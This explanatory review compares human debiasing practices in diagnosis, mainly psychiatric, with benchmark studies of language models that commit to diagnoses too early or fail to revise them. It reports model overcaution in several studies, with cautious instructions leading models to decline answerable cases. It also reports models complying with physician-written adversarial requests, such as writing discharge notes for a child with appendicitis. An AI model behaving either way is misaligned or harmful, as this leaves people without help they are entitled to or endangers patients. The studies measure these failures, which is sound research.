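A second opinion brings in someone who isn't committed to the first diagnosis. Early studies of second opinions and of group diagnosis in medicine have had favourable results. The benefit probably depends on what the second person hears before assessing the patient. In the mannequin trial, students who had heard another doctor's wrong diagnosis were far less likely to recognise the heart attack. A colleague who receives a referral letter saying "depression, please confirm" is in much the same position as those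 students.

Dutch police introduced a version of the second opinion after the park case. An investigator from outside the team checks whether the evidence supports the team's theory and whether the team has pursued the alternatives. According to Lenz and colleagues, this check can encourage critical thinking, but its effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team leader is to criticism.

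### Bias or missing knowledge

The disappointing results of courses on bias belong to a long dispute over what causes diagnostic errors. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, holds that many begin in intuitive thinking, and that doctors can learn to recognise when their intuition may mislead them and override it. He also favours forcing strategies, which don't rely on the doctor noticing anything, just as a cash machine makes people take their card back. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) reviews ways of changing how doctors think and the obstacles to doing so.

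Mamede has also worked with Norman and Schmidt, who think that most errors come from gaps in knowledge. They argue that slow thinking also leads to errors and can't help a doctor who doesn't know the relevant facts. In their reading of the research, teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, but helping them reorganise what they know has small, consistent benefits. They accept that bias and ignorance probably both contribute. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues continued the argument in *In Reply to Croskerry and to Patel and Bergl* (2017). Later, *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, put knowledge at the centre of diagnostic expertise.

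Mamede and colleagues' "immunisation" experiment is the best test of the knowledge view. They recruited 91 second-year residents in Brazil, each of whom spent two hours on vignettes about either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. The residents worked through the steps of deliberate reflection, picked out the findings that distinguish each disease from similar ones, and compared their answers with experts' answers.

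A week later, in a seemingly unrelated study, the participants read a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed six new vignettes. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but all had other causes. The researchers expected availability bias, in which a diagnosis seems more likely because it comes easily to mind.

Each resident had trained on only one of the two groups of diseases, so the accuracy scores (0 to 1) fall into four cells.

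| | Trained on these diseases | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Had just read about a look-alike | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Had not | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The training made a clear difference only when a look-alike had primed the residents to make a mistake. Without one, the gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. A general habit of comparing diagnoses doesn't explain the benefit, because all the residents had practised comparing diagnoses, and those who had practised on the wrong diseases weren't protected.

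A second experiment, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), measured residents' knowledge instead of teaching it. Sixty-two residents in Rotterdam diagnosed eight cases, four of which resembled diseases they had just read about. They then had two seconds to decide whether each finding they were shown belonged to a disease. The half who did better on the findings that distinguish the diseases gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times across the four cases, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both halves took about 80 seconds per case, so the better-informed residents hadn't resisted the bias by thinking for longer. The two halves may have differed in other ways, though, because the researchers couldn't assign residents to a level of knowledge.

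Defenders of bias training have some good replies. Graber and colleagues attributed only about 3% of the 100 errors they studied to missing knowledge. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes the view that missing knowledge is the main cause, and argues that finding out where the reasoning went wrong is essential after an error. This is hard because the steps are fast and doctors rarely write them down. Knowledge of look-alike diseases is also specific to those diseases. Two hours of training on jaundice did not improve the diagnosis of diarrhoea, and nobody can run a session for every pair of diseases that doctors confuse. A general habit of checking would apply to all of them if it worked.

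The other side replies that reviewers can mistake a gap in knowledge for faulty reasoning, especially when the gap is small. For example, a doctor may have heard of a disease but not know the one finding that would have suggested it.

The evidence so far favours teaching diagnostic knowledge over teaching about bias, because it has reduced biased errors in a randomised experiment and courses on bias mostly haven't. But the experiment used difficult vignettes, none of them psychiatric, and even the residents who had the training scored only 0.40. It also tested availability bias, not premature closure. An equivalent for Dana's doctor would be a session on telling bipolar depression from ordinary depression, which researchers could test in the same way.

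### Outcome monitoring in psychotherapy

In outcome monitoring, the client fills in a questionnaire regularly, often at every session, and the therapist sees the result. According to *Progress feedback and the OQ system*, Michael Lambert wanted to reduce the number of clients who get worse, and for this he needed a self-report measure that took about five minutes and would pick up important changes. The best-known measure to come from this work is the 45-item Outcome Questionnaire (OQ-45). Another widely used system, PCOMS, combines a short scale on how the client is doing with one on how the session went.

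Some systems show the therapist only the scores. Others compare them with the course that similar clients have followed, and send an alert when a client is doing much worse than expected, which researchers call "not on track". The fullest systems add clinical support tools, which are further questionnaires and suggestions that help the therapist work out what is hindering progress. Barkham, De Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback*, show the graph of a client whose symptoms crossed the warning line at session nine. The tools pointed to problems with motivation and with the client's relationship with the therapist, which the therapist could then address.

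The most comprehensive meta-analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), covers 58 studies with 21,699 patients. It gives effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average improvement divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

| Clients and type of feedback | Effect on symptoms (*d*) |
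|---|---|
| All clients | 0.15 |
| Not on track, all types of feedback | 0.17 |
| Not on track, scores only | 0.04 |
| Not on track, scores compared with expected progress | 0.12 |
| Not on track, with clinical support tools | 0.36 |

An effect of 0.15 is small. A randomly chosen client whose therapist got feedback would do better than one whose therapist didn't about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For clients not on track whose therapists had support tools, the figure is about 60%. These gains are in addition to those from the therapy itself, and a questionnaire costs little. Fewer clients also dropped out with feedback (20.9%) than without it (24.5%).

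The figure for support tools comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between those studies may account for part of it. Barkham and colleagues list seven meta-analyses of feedback for clients not on track, with estimated effects ranging from the 0.17 in the table to 0.53. A Cochrane review found an effect of 0.22 and graded the evidence as low quality, according to *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation*.

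The overall effect of feedback has shrunk as more researchers have tested it. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* reports an average of 0.39 in an early meta-analysis of three studies and 0.10 in a later one of twelve. de Jong and colleagues found larger effects in the United States (0.23) than elsewhere (0.11). They also found an effect of 0.19 when researchers judged success by the same questionnaire that provided the feedback, and 0.08 when they used a separate one. Clients who know that their therapist reads the questionnaire may adjust their answers, or therapists may work on whatever it asks about. Either would make the treatment look better than it was.

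Lambert's original aim was to prevent deterioration, which therapists may rarely foresee, as Hannan and colleagues found. It's unclear whether warning therapists prevents it. In the 26 studies that reported deterioration, 4.6% of clients got worse with feedback and 5.4% without, a difference that chance could explain.

Several trials found no benefit, and Barkham and colleagues suggest a different reason for each. One trial had too few patients and poor uptake by therapists, another in Chile had a complicated design, one in emergency psychiatry used a system that didn't suit its patients, and one gave feedback too rarely. These explanations are plausible, but flaws are easy to find after a trial has failed, and successful trials often have the same ones. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a protocol for a new trial, describes the studies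 in this field as often too small and of poor quality.

Whether therapists use the feedback seems to matter. In one Dutch trial, only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and feedback helped only those therapists' clients, though these therapists may have been more responsive in general. Feedback may also harm some people. Severely ill patients sometimes did worse when the feedback was negative and their therapists had no support tools, and Barkham and colleagues report a temporary rise in distress among some patients with personality disorders.

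### Rethinking old evidence and getting new evidence

Outcome monitoring differs from the other practices in giving the clinician new information. Suppose Dana's doctor knows only about her low mood and poor sleep. On the earlier invented figures, the chance of bipolar disorder is 20%. If the doctor has lowered that estimate to 5% because the poor sleep seemed to confirm depression, reflection could bring it back to 20%, but thinking further about the same two facts can't justify a higher estimate. Asking about high energy would move the estimate to 64% or 8%, depending on her answer.

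A checklist or a list of alternatives can lead to that question, as it did with the man in the wheelchair, but only if the doctor thinks of the right alternative and then asks. Vignette experiments mostly leave out the asking. The Brazilian vignettes, for example, contained everything the residents needed, so the experiment tested whether they noticed the right fact, not whether they would have asked for it. Reflection could therefore help less in a clinic than on paper if doctors only reread their notes, or more if it prompts them to go back to the patient.

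Therapists who give questionnaires regularly get new scores whether or not they suspect a problem. A therapist who is sure that withdrawal explains Dana's low mood will still see that Dana's score hasn't changed in eight weeks. As the earlier calculation showed, the score is weak evidence about the cause, but it is evidence the therapist didn't choose.

The alert doesn't identify what is wrong, which may be why feedback works better with support tools. Those tools assess motivation, social support, life events and the relationship with the therapist. Dana's therapist could respond to an alert by working on Dana's motivation and still keep the same formulation for another two months. The trials show that feedback helps a little, but they didn't record how often therapists changed their explanation of a client's trouble, so they don't show that feedback helps by reopening a formulation.

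### Ranking the practices

The list below ranks practices by how strong the evidence is that they improve diagnoses or outcomes. Outcome monitoring comes first because many trials have tested it with real patients, though its effect is small. Deliberate reflection and teaching about look-alikes rank close together. More experiments have tested reflection, but the single randomised experiment on look-alikes better isolates the effect of the teaching. Checklists and second opinions are in the middle because they still lack good tests, whereas researchers have repeatedly tested the practices at the bottom and mostly found no benefit.

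| Rank | Practice | Evidence | Real patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcome monitoring, especially with support tools | 58 studies, small average benefit | Yes |
| 2 | Deliberate reflection | Two favourable reviews, benefit mainly on difficult cases, at least one null trial | Hardly any |
| 3 | Teaching what separates look-alike diseases | One randomised experiment and one correlational study, both favourable | No |
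| 4 | Second opinions | Early favourable studies, probably better if independent | Some |
| 5 | Considering the opposite and listing alternatives | Mixed results, mostly from outside medicine | No |
| 6 | Checklists and time-outs | More alternatives in classroom studies, good opinions from users | Users' opinions only |
| 7 | Slowing down | No gain in accuracy from instructions to be thorough | No |
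| 8 | Teaching about biases | More awareness, no fall in errors where measured | Unclear |

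## Tests of whether language models diagnose too early and correct themselves

Language models do very well on medical exam questions, which supply all the necessary facts and always include the right answer among the options. Someone who tells a chatbot that she can't sleep and has stopped seeing her friends has given it only two facts, and the right explanation may never come up. Several teams have tested what models do when facts are missing or arrive a few at a time. They can run comparisons that are impossible with doctors, such as giving a model the same case twice with the facts in a different order, because it won't remember the first time. But they used written notes, exam questions or characters played by another model instead of real patients, and they usually had a model mark the answers.

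### Answering without enough to go on

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure in a language model as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty, meaning that the model gives an answer or advice when it should have asked for more information, declined, or sent the person to urgent care. The researchers tested five models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) on three kinds of question, using a plain instruction and then a more cautious one for each.

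The first kind was multiple-choice exam questions, with the correct option removed from half of them. Both instructions allowed the models to decline to answer. With the plain instruction, they still chose a wrong option for about 71% of the altered questions from MedQA, a collection based on US licensing exams. The cautious instruction was to answer only if highly confident, because "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess".

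| Rate of premature closure, plain → cautious instruction | Altered exam questions | Health questions | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

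Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions, but it also got fewer of the unaltered ones right. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. These questions don't really test whether a model waits for information, since each case description is complete and a good doctor could often name the diagnosis without seeing any options. The model's mistake is choosing the most plausible diagnosis from a list of wrong ones, much like the calculation about Dana that divided 100% between two wrong diagnoses.

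The second kind of test is closer to an ordinary chat. Handler and colleagues took 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. The models committed prematurely in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of cases when a question was vague but seemed low-risk, compared with 5% to 36% when it was vague but possibly urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing information, perhaps because their training emphasizes urgent symptoms more.

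The two ranges measure different things, though. Models avoided errors on low-risk questions by asking for more detail, but on urgent ones by sending the person for care. A model that told everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance and never asked anything could therefore have had a perfect score on the urgent questions. The contrast shows that models are fairly good at recognising emergencies, but not that they notice missing information better when the stakes are high.

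Some replies that counted as errors also weren't premature closure in the usual sense. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice. Handler and colleagues use this as an example of closure, but a doctor who lists several causes is still considering alternatives and has only failed to ask which one is likely.

For these questions, the plain instruction was to give a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which probably encouraged the models to answer straight away. The cautious instruction was to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. It lowered premature closure by only four to eight percentage points. It also did little harm, since the models held back on about 3.5% of the questions that contained enough information with either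 instruction. But it didn't include asking a question, so the experiment can't show how well that would work.

The adversarial requests were 191 messages that physicians wrote to push models into unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes prescribing oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes under both instructions without questioning the plan. Errors like this may come as much from obeying the user as from premature closure.

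GPT-5.4 was the main judge of the replies, including its own, and it had the lowest rate of premature closure on the ordinary health questions. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.69), but it was also one of the five models tested.

### Psychiatric notes, one section at a time

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on its own benchmark, Safe-Psych, which contains 1,048 real, anonymised psychiatric notes from one Romanian hospital. A language model translated the notes into English. Each note has up to five sections: the symptoms on arrival, whether the patient has a psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's tests, and other relevant illnesses.

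Two psychiatrists read every note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. They agreed about 90% of the time on whether a note had enough information (a kappa of 0.59), and a third psychiatrist settled the disagreements. Because the psychiatrists chose the section after reading the whole note, hindsight may have made the early sections look more conclusive than they were. That would make the test lenient, and any diagnosis that was premature by its standard would also be premature by a stricter one.

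The nine models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral 3.1, Qwen 3, two sizes of Gemma 3, and two models with medical training, MedGemma and Med42. In the staged version, each model read the first section and replied. If it gave a diagnosis, the case ended. If it asked for specific information, it received the next section, regardless of what it had asked for.

Given an instruction that Presacan and colleagues call neutral, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before the psychiatrists thought one was possible. When the first section of a case wasn't enough for a diagnosis, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 asked for more information in over half of those cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than a tenth.

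But the instruction encouraged the models to diagnose. It told them to provide a psychiatric diagnosis and its code in a single paragraph, and added only that more information might become available. A trainee given this instruction by a supervisor would probably name a diagnosis too. Two of the models still asked for more information so often that this may be the more surprising result.

A second instruction told the models to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, to ask for more information if it might help, and to abstain at the end if they still couldn't reach a reliable diagnosis. This greatly reduced premature diagnoses and increased the number made at the right time. It also left many patients with no diagnosis, including some whose notes had enough evidence for one.

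The same trade-off appeared when the models read the whole note at once and were told they could abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient, and the larger Gemma 3 diagnosed over 90%. Mistral 3.1 made this error less often, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient, an error called over-abstention. In general, the models that made fewer unsupported diagnoses abstained more often when the notes were sufficient, which suggests that the instruction made them more reluctant to answer without making them much better at recognising when they had enough information.

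How much this matters depends on how often information is missing. Only about 9% of these notes had too little information for a diagnosis. Among 1,000 patients with notes like these, if the share of sufficient notes for which a model withheld a diagnosis rose by ten percentage points, 91 more people would miss a diagnosis they could have had. Preventing every unsupported diagnosis would spare at most 90. However, the researchers deliberately picked long notes. Most people's first message to a chatbot would not contain enough information for a diagnosis, so a cautious model would make fewer mistakes there.

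The marking scheme also affects what these figures mean. A reply that gave one diagnosis and then asked for something specific counted as asking for clarification. A reply that listed several possible diagnoses but asked for nothing specific counted as abstaining. A model could therefore diagnose Dana with depression, ask about periods of high mood, and still get credit for holding off on a diagnosis.

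### Interviews in which the model has to ask

In Safe-Psych, any specific request brought up the next section, so a model didn't need to ask a good question. In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the information a model gets depends on what it asks. *DIPSY* has 345 simulated patients, covering 23 psychiatric disorders. Each patient has a hidden profile of symptoms, their duration and their effects on daily life, and begins with one complaint in everyday language. After each question, one step of the program picks the one profile item the question is about, and a second step, given only that item, writes the patient's answer. If nothing in the profile matches, the patient says they are unsure or haven't noticed anything like that.

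This design stops a talkative simulated patient from giving away the diagnosis. For a patient like Dana, the simulation would withhold an item about ten days of high energy until the model asked a closely related question.

After each answer from the patient, the model being tested listed the diagnoses it was considering, then asked another question or stopped, for up to 20 turns. Shin and colleagues compared each list with the disorders that still fitted what the patient had said. They also scored whether each question addressed something useful and unresolved, and how much of the evidence required for its final diagnosis the model had collected, even if that diagnosis was wrong. All these scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the results when GPT 5.6 Terra played the patients and did the scoring.

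| Model | Fit of its list | Useful questions | Turns | Evidence for its own diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 0.69 | 76% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 15.1 | 0.73 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.46 | 0.55 | 7.3 | 0.67 | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 11.5 | 0.58 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.24 | 19.4 | 0.63 | 41% |

Shorter interviews weren't necessarily less accurate. Gemini 3.8 Flash took about half as many turns as GPT 5.4 and was nearly as accurate, while Llama 3.3 used almost all its turns and did worst. Interview length also depended on which model played the patients. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played them instead, GPT 5.4's interviews fell from 15 turns to 11.

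One interview shows premature closure more clearly than any of the averages. The patient had bipolar II disorder, in which periods of high mood are milder than in bipolar I. By the seventh turn, Qwen3 235B was considering only major depression. At the ninth, the patient described taking on extra work and sending people ideas unprompted, which should have raised the possibility of bipolar disorder. Qwen3 still considered only depression and kept asking for evidence of it. Its final diagnosis was wrong, but it received a perfect score of 1.00 for evidence because it had collected everything a diagnosis of depression requires.

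Shin and colleagues found that Qwen3 235B gave a wrong diagnosis with an evidence score of at least 0.5 in 19% of interviews, and Llama 3.3 did so in 30%. Those interviews may not all have gone like the one above, because many disorders share symptoms and a model can collect half the evidence for the wrong disorder without ignoring anything.

The score for useful questions would not detect this kind of error, because a question scores well if it helps with whatever diagnoses the model is already considering. Once depression is the only one left, a question about low mood can get full marks because the diagnosis requires low mood. Similarly, the question about poor sleep in the earlier example felt like progress but couldn't distinguish Dana's two possible disorders.

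Most of the models also left too many plausible disorders off their lists, which Shin and colleagues interpret as ruling out alternatives too early. Part of this comes from the scoring, because the reference list always includes the correct disorder, even before the patient has said anything that points to it. A model can therefore lose marks for not guessing. Two psychiatrists also rated the models' lists, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the scores (0.43).

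The simulated patients were also easier to diagnose than many real ones. Each fully met the criteria for the disorder in its profile and described the relevant experience when a question touched on it. Dana, by contrast, might well say no if asked about abnormal moods.

### Whether models correct an early answer

An early diagnosis does less harm if the model revises it when new facts arrive. The best-known evidence that models often fail to revise their answers comes from outside medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete tasks, such as a maths problem or a request for a short program, and revealed them a piece at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

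"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower when the models received a task in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. On the maths and programming tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth.

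This comparison doesn't prove that waiting helps, because the experiment didn't control when the models answered. Some problems may both lead models to answer early and be harder to get right. The simulation's rules may also have exaggerated the difference. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so if Laban and colleagues divided each conversation into fifths by its actual length, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth.

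Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, varied when models saw the question. Their benchmark, MINT, splits 1,035 exam-style medical cases into pieces. In one version, 11 models saw the question and answer options first, were told to wait to answer until they had enough information, and could change their answer later. In the other, the question came only at the end. The table shows accuracy on the 600 MedQA cases for five of the models.

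| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42 70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 67.9% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% |

Many models answered early. More than 55% of answers came within the first two turns, and Med42 70B nearly always answered before it had received any facts about the patient. Fang and colleagues recommend asking the diagnostic question later, and report that this raised accuracy by up to 62.6 percentage points. A large improvement is not surprising, because that figure compares a first answer based on part of the case with an answer based on all of it.

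The last two columns make a fairer comparison, because in both the model had seen the whole case. The difference is 0.2 points for GPT-5-mini, which often answered too early but changed 20% of its answers from wrong to right and only 1.7% from right to wrong. For the two medical models, the differences are about 11 and 25 points, so seeing the question early seems to have made even their final answers less accurate.

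Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to answer 22% of the MedQA cases when the question came first, compared with 2% when it came last. An instruction to wait had again led the model to abstain too often. Its measured accuracy was slightly higher with the question first, but the accuracy figures exclude unanswered cases.

Multiple-choice options probably make it easier for a model to correct an early wrong diagnosis, because the right disease is still in the list and the model only has to switch to it when it becomes the better fit. In a chat about low mood, nobody supplies a list that includes bipolar disorder. Asking the question late isn't practical there either, because people usually begin by saying what they want to know.

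Fang and colleagues also changed when the laboratory results appeared in each case. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the results in 75% of cases when they came at the second turn, 14% when they came in the middle and 8% when they came last. They call such results "lures". The drop is partly automatic, since a model that has already answered by the fourth turn can't give its first answer at the tenth. The percentages could have come from a sample of only 36 cases. Still, 75% is high for such an early turn, and it would be worth knowing whether a striking remark such as "I think I'm depressed" has the same effect.

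### Losing the second diagnosis

Correction can also mean adding a diagnosis. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with one to four physical illnesses and told six models to name every illness the patient had. The models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4, GPT-5.6, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each could ask up to 20 questions, and none named exactly the right set of illnesses in more than 10% of interviews.

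In one experiment, GPT-5.6 interviewed patients who had two equally severe illnesses. The researchers ran each interview twice, opening once with findings from one illness and once with findings from the other. GPT-5.6 found the illness whose findings came first about twice as often as the other one. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 found the second illness 37% of the time when the opening included two symptoms that belonged only to the first illness, and 51% of the time when it included two symptoms that both illnesses shared.

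Kesmen and colleagues call this anchoring. The first experiment shows that the opening affects the result, because only the opening changed. But an opening about one illness gives the model more evidence for it, and a perfectly rational doctor with limited time might also find that illness more often. So the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 gave those first facts more weight than they deserved.

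Stopping too soon explains little of the failure. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 keep going for 20 questions, it found an average of 1.3 of the illnesses in patients with two and 1.9 in patients with four, and the extra questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses. Even when given the complete record of patients with two illnesses, GPT-5.6 named exactly those two in only 10% of the cases built from DDXPlus, one of the benchmark's two data sources. A simple statistical classifier identified the full set of illnesses in most cases from the same kind of record, although it had presumably learned from cases built by the same rules.

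In a set of respiratory cases, Kesmen and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with a program that always chose the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, which is the measure Willis applied to the woman with a cough. GPT-5.6 asked more questions and learned less from each. It still trailed the program when given the same evidence, so it was worse at both gathering facts and interpreting them.

Models differ greatly in how often they correct an early wrong diagnosis. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds and let them request test results in each round. By the last round, the models had corrected 34% of the first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors and Claude Opus 4.6 seven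 of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. About half of the correct first diagnoses later became wrong or incomplete, mostly because the last round required a precise subtype, which models that still had the right disease failed to specify.

Newer models generally did better in that study, and in MINT the strongest models recovered almost completely. But in the altered exam questions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose a wrong option more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6, one of the most recent models in any of these tests, still lost second diagnoses. Stronger models seem better at using new evidence, but there is less sign that they are better at identifying when more evidence is needed. The studies used different models and tasks, so this pattern is tentative.

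### How an early answer could affect later ones

A chat model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Some systems also keep a separate record of hypotheses, but an ordinary chatbot may have only the transcript. Suppose the first reply to Dana says that this sounds like depression and suggests a small activity. That reply is then part of the input for the second. Nothing in the text marks depression as a guess, and a reply that continues from it will tend to be about depression too.

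Laban and colleagues ran an experiment that partly tests this explanation. They gave GPT-4o a task in pieces over a conversation, then sent a final message that repeated all the pieces. Its average score was 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same combined message with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini similarly scored 66.5 with the earlier conversation and 84.4 without it. The final messages contained the same facts, so the earlier conversation must have caused the difference.

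The experiment doesn't show which part of the conversation was responsible. It could have been the model's own wrong answers, as Laban and colleagues suspect, or the amount of text. Researchers could find out by deleting the sentence about depression from the transcript, or replacing it with one about bipolar disorder, and then letting the model continue from the same point.

An early diagnosis in the transcript can't be the whole explanation, though. In CLIMB, the model normally only asked questions until its final answer, so it had no written diagnosis to repeat, but the opening still influenced what it found. A series of questions about one illness can apparently keep an interview on that illness, which is how an implicit formulation might work in a chat. In DIPSY, the program showed each model its previous list of diagnoses at every turn. This may have helped keep Qwen3 on depression,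 but that is only a guess without a version that leaves the list out.

| Possible cause of early or lasting commitment | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction asks for an answer | Cautious wording reduced commitment in Handler and colleagues' and Presacan and colleagues' tests | Shown, though it doesn't explain all of the errors |
| The earlier conversation interferes with later answers | The same facts produced better answers without it | Shown for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, outside medicine |
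| The opening facts steer the interview | The same patients with different openings | Shown for GPT-5.6 with simulated physical illness |
| The model relies on its own wrong answer | Later first attempts went with higher scores | Conjecture |
| Training rewards complete answers, or uses mostly complete cases | No direct test in these studies | Conjecture |

### Similar errors in people and models

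Braitsch and colleagues write that the models they tested showed the same biases as novice clinicians, including anchoring and premature closure. They base this partly on the written reasoning that 17 of the models produced before answering. However, only 89 of 1,008 pieces of reasoning (9%) were found to contain biases or other reasoning errors, far fewer than the number of wrong or incomplete diagnoses. About 91% of the pieces passed a standard for good clinical reasoning. A model can evidently write a sensible justification for a wrong diagnosis, so its written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it went wrong.

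Researchers who study doctors also have to infer a thought process from its results, as Zwaan and colleagues' experts did. With a model the inference is weaker still, because the usual explanations of human closure may not apply. A doctor may stop early because other patients are waiting or because uncertainty is uncomfortable. A chatbot isn't under pressure from waiting patients, and we don't need to assume that it feels discomfort to explain why it gives a diagnosis when instructed to.

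The closest human parallel may be the mannequin trial, in which many students seem to have accepted a family doctor's wrong diagnosis without question. A model could similarly accept a wrong diagnosis from earlier in the transcript. But the students could remember that the diagnosis came from someone else, and nobody knows whether a model treats its own earlier guess differently from a fact the patient supplied.

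More thinking time doesn't reliably solve the problem for doctors or language models. Instructions to slow down haven't made doctors more accurate. When Presacan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason, its diagnoses improved, but it still often diagnosed patients whose notes were insufficient and declined to diagnose many whose notes were adequate. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Laban and colleagues think these models' longer replies allowed more unfounded assumptions, an explanation that wouldn't apply to doctors who silently think for longer.

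Models also vary from run to run, which is hard to study in people because a doctor can meet Dana for the first time only once. When Laban and colleagues ran the same piecemeal task ten times with the same model, the gap between its good and bad runs averaged about 50 points out of 100. A chatbot that starts afresh with Dana each time might ask about high energy in one conversation and suggest a list of pleasant activities in another. A single transcript is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would make the same mistake.

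## What chatbots do when people ask for mental health support

Most people who tell a chatbot about their troubles want advice or comfort. They don't supply clinical notes or ask for a diagnosis, as researchers did in those tests. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching estimate from a nationally representative survey in November 2025. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) gives that estimate as 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people. Most of these users found the advice helpful. Nearly two-thirds had never told anyone that they used chatbots this way, so if the advice rests on a wrong explanation,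 often nobody else could notice.

Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe distress, the share is almost half. The share of all adults must be lower, because these figures leave out people who don't use generative AI. The US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, so most of this support comes from products that no regulator has checked for that purpose.

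### Advice before questions

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots the same two scripted conversations. In one, a man's parents disapprove of his girlfriend. In the other, someone describes depression and social anxiety, and later mentions suicidal thoughts. Each script had five or six messages, and the therapists typed a reply to each message as if they were texting a real person. The chatbots were the versions available in May 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion apps Replika and Pi. Two raters then counted the therapy techniques in each reply, using a standard list.

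| Average per participant or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explained something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the person said or did | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the person | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

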